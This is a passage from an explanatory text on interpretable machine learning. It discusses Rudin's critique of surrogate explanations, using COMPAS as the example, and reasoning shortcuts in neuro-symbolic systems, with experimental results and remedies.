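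Rudin considers it a more important problem that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate could use race to reproduce the scores of a model that doesn't use it.

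She also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate, particularly on structured data with meaningful features. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is about as accurate as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results and correcting the data led to larger improvements.

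Complexity also causes mistakes when people use a model. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, which staff enter by hand. If they mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one.

There are several possible replies:

- **Perfect fidelity doesn't always make the original unnecessary.** *NN2Rules* matched an income network exactly, but its 12,802 rules are no easier to read than the network.
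- **Users can often find the wrong explanations.** Anyone who can run the network and the surrogate on a case can see whether they agree. This answers the 90% example, but it doesn't answer the COMPAS objection, because two models can give the same output for different reasons.
- **An interpretable model may not be available.** Vidal and Ferry support much of Rudin's position, since many models often have nearly the same accuracy and the user can choose a simple one. But they consider explanations particularly important where a transparent design isn't feasible, while warning that explanations can mislead. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features, and she makes a weaker claim about images, where only some forms of interpretability come without a loss of accuracy.

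She argues against surrogates that explain a network still in use. That is no reason to reject an extracted rule set that replaces the network and passes its own tests.

### Correct answers from the wrong concepts

Building rules into a system doesn't ensure that its symbols mean what their names suggest. Suppose a network has to recognise two yes/no concepts, c1 and c2, in an image, and the fixed rule is "y is c1 XOR c2", so y is 1 when exactly one of them is true. A network that gets both concepts backwards still gets every label right:

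| True c1, c2 | Predicted c1, c2 | Label from either pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls this a reasoning shortcut, in which the system fits the training labels as well as possible but its concepts are wrong. More data won't help, because the table already covers every case.

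They also show how to count the shortcuts. Under simplifying assumptions, the number of best solutions equals the number of mappings from true concepts to predicted ones that keep every training label correct. With two-concept XOR, each of the four true combinations can map to either of two combinations with the right label, which gives 2⁴ = 16 solutions, only one of which is intended. With three concepts, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 solutions.

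Shortcuts cause no trouble if people use only the labels and the labels still follow the rules, but they matter when someone reuses the concepts. For example, if a new rule triggers an alarm whenever c1 is true, the network with reversed concepts gets every case wrong.

In the driving example, a network can label pedestrians as red lights and the car will still stop at the right times. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. During an emergency, the ambulance would then fail to stop for pedestrians. The car's explanations would also be wrong, since they would give a red light as the reason for stopping when there was only a pedestrian. Formal verification can fail too, because a proof that the car stops for every "pedestrian" covers only what the network classifies as a pedestrian.

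The earlier transfer argument also applies to this gap. If the inference layer always follows the rules, the car can break the real traffic rule only on images where at least one relevant concept is wrong. The violation rate is therefore at most the concept error rate, which takes the place of the disagreement rate between a surrogate and a network.

Extracted rules have this problem only if they use learned concepts. A TREPAN tree for loans tests recorded facts such as "missed payment". A record may be wrong, but training can't change what the field means. Rules over image filters can be wrong in two ways, because they may not match the network's behavior and the names given to the filters may be misleading.

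### How often shortcuts occur, and what reduces them

Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system until they had 30 runs of each that fitted the labels almost perfectly, then counted the runs with shortcuts. The tasks were three-concept XOR and adding two handwritten digits, and the training data covered every combination.

| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
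|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Digit addition | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, with each concept predicted separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the last row, they made each predicted concept depend only on the matching true one. They suggest doing this by using the same network for every concept. Sharing a network works for digit addition because the sum of two identical digits determines what each digit is. If 3 + 3 must equal 6, the network has to read each 3 as a 3. Sharing also works for three-concept XOR, because reversing all three concepts changes the label. It would not work for two-concept XOR, because a shared network can still reverse both concepts without changing the label.

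It also fails when combinations are missing from the training data. In a digit-addition task whose training data included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, the systems used one network for all the digits but still learned to identify them incorrectly. Their F₁ scores were between 85.1% and 99.3% for the sums but at most 0.3% for the digits.

Adding another task can rule out shortcuts, because the same concepts must then satisfy both sets of rules. Suppose the two-concept network must also predict "c1 AND c2". The number of solutions falls from 16 to 4, and if the two concepts share a network, only the intended solution remains. In an experiment with three pairs of digits, training on sums alone gave digit scores of about 0%, while training on both sums and products gave at least 98.3%. Outside arithmetic, it may be hard to find a second task that separates the concepts.

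Labelling some concepts directly is more widely applicable. On real driving images with 21 concepts, Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog with concept labels and with an entropy penalty, which discourages the network from using only a few concept values:

| Training | F₁ for actions | F₁ for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| With entropy penalty | 72.1% | 48.1% |
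| With concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| With both | 68.3% | 61.7% |

Concept labels improved the concepts by 21.1 points but lowered the action score by 3.2 points. The entropy penalty gave the best action score but left the concepts much worse than concept labels did, so someone choosing a system by its driving decisions would pick one with poor concepts. Some of the concept labels for turning left were wrong, which limited the improvement.

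Marconato and colleagues say in their overview that it is difficult to gauge how common shortcuts are in deployed systems, although many benchmark studies have found them. They list newer remedies, such as prototypes and contrastive learning, but consider finding effective remedies that need little labelling an open problem.

Designers may be able to find some shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats this as a search for alternative concept mappings that satisfy all the constraints, and traces shortcuts to symmetries in those constraints. In one example with four digits and a set of addition constraints, a mapping that swaps 1 and 2 satisfies them all. A designer who found such a swap could add a constraint that distinguishes the two digits, or label a few examples of each.

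Another approach is to identify which concepts the training didn't settle, for example by training several networks and comparing them. In the two-concept XOR task, if half the networks learned the intended concepts and half learned the reverse, they would agree on every label but split evenly on c1 and c2. A user could see from the split that those concepts shouldn't be reused, but there would be no split if every network had learned the same shortcut.
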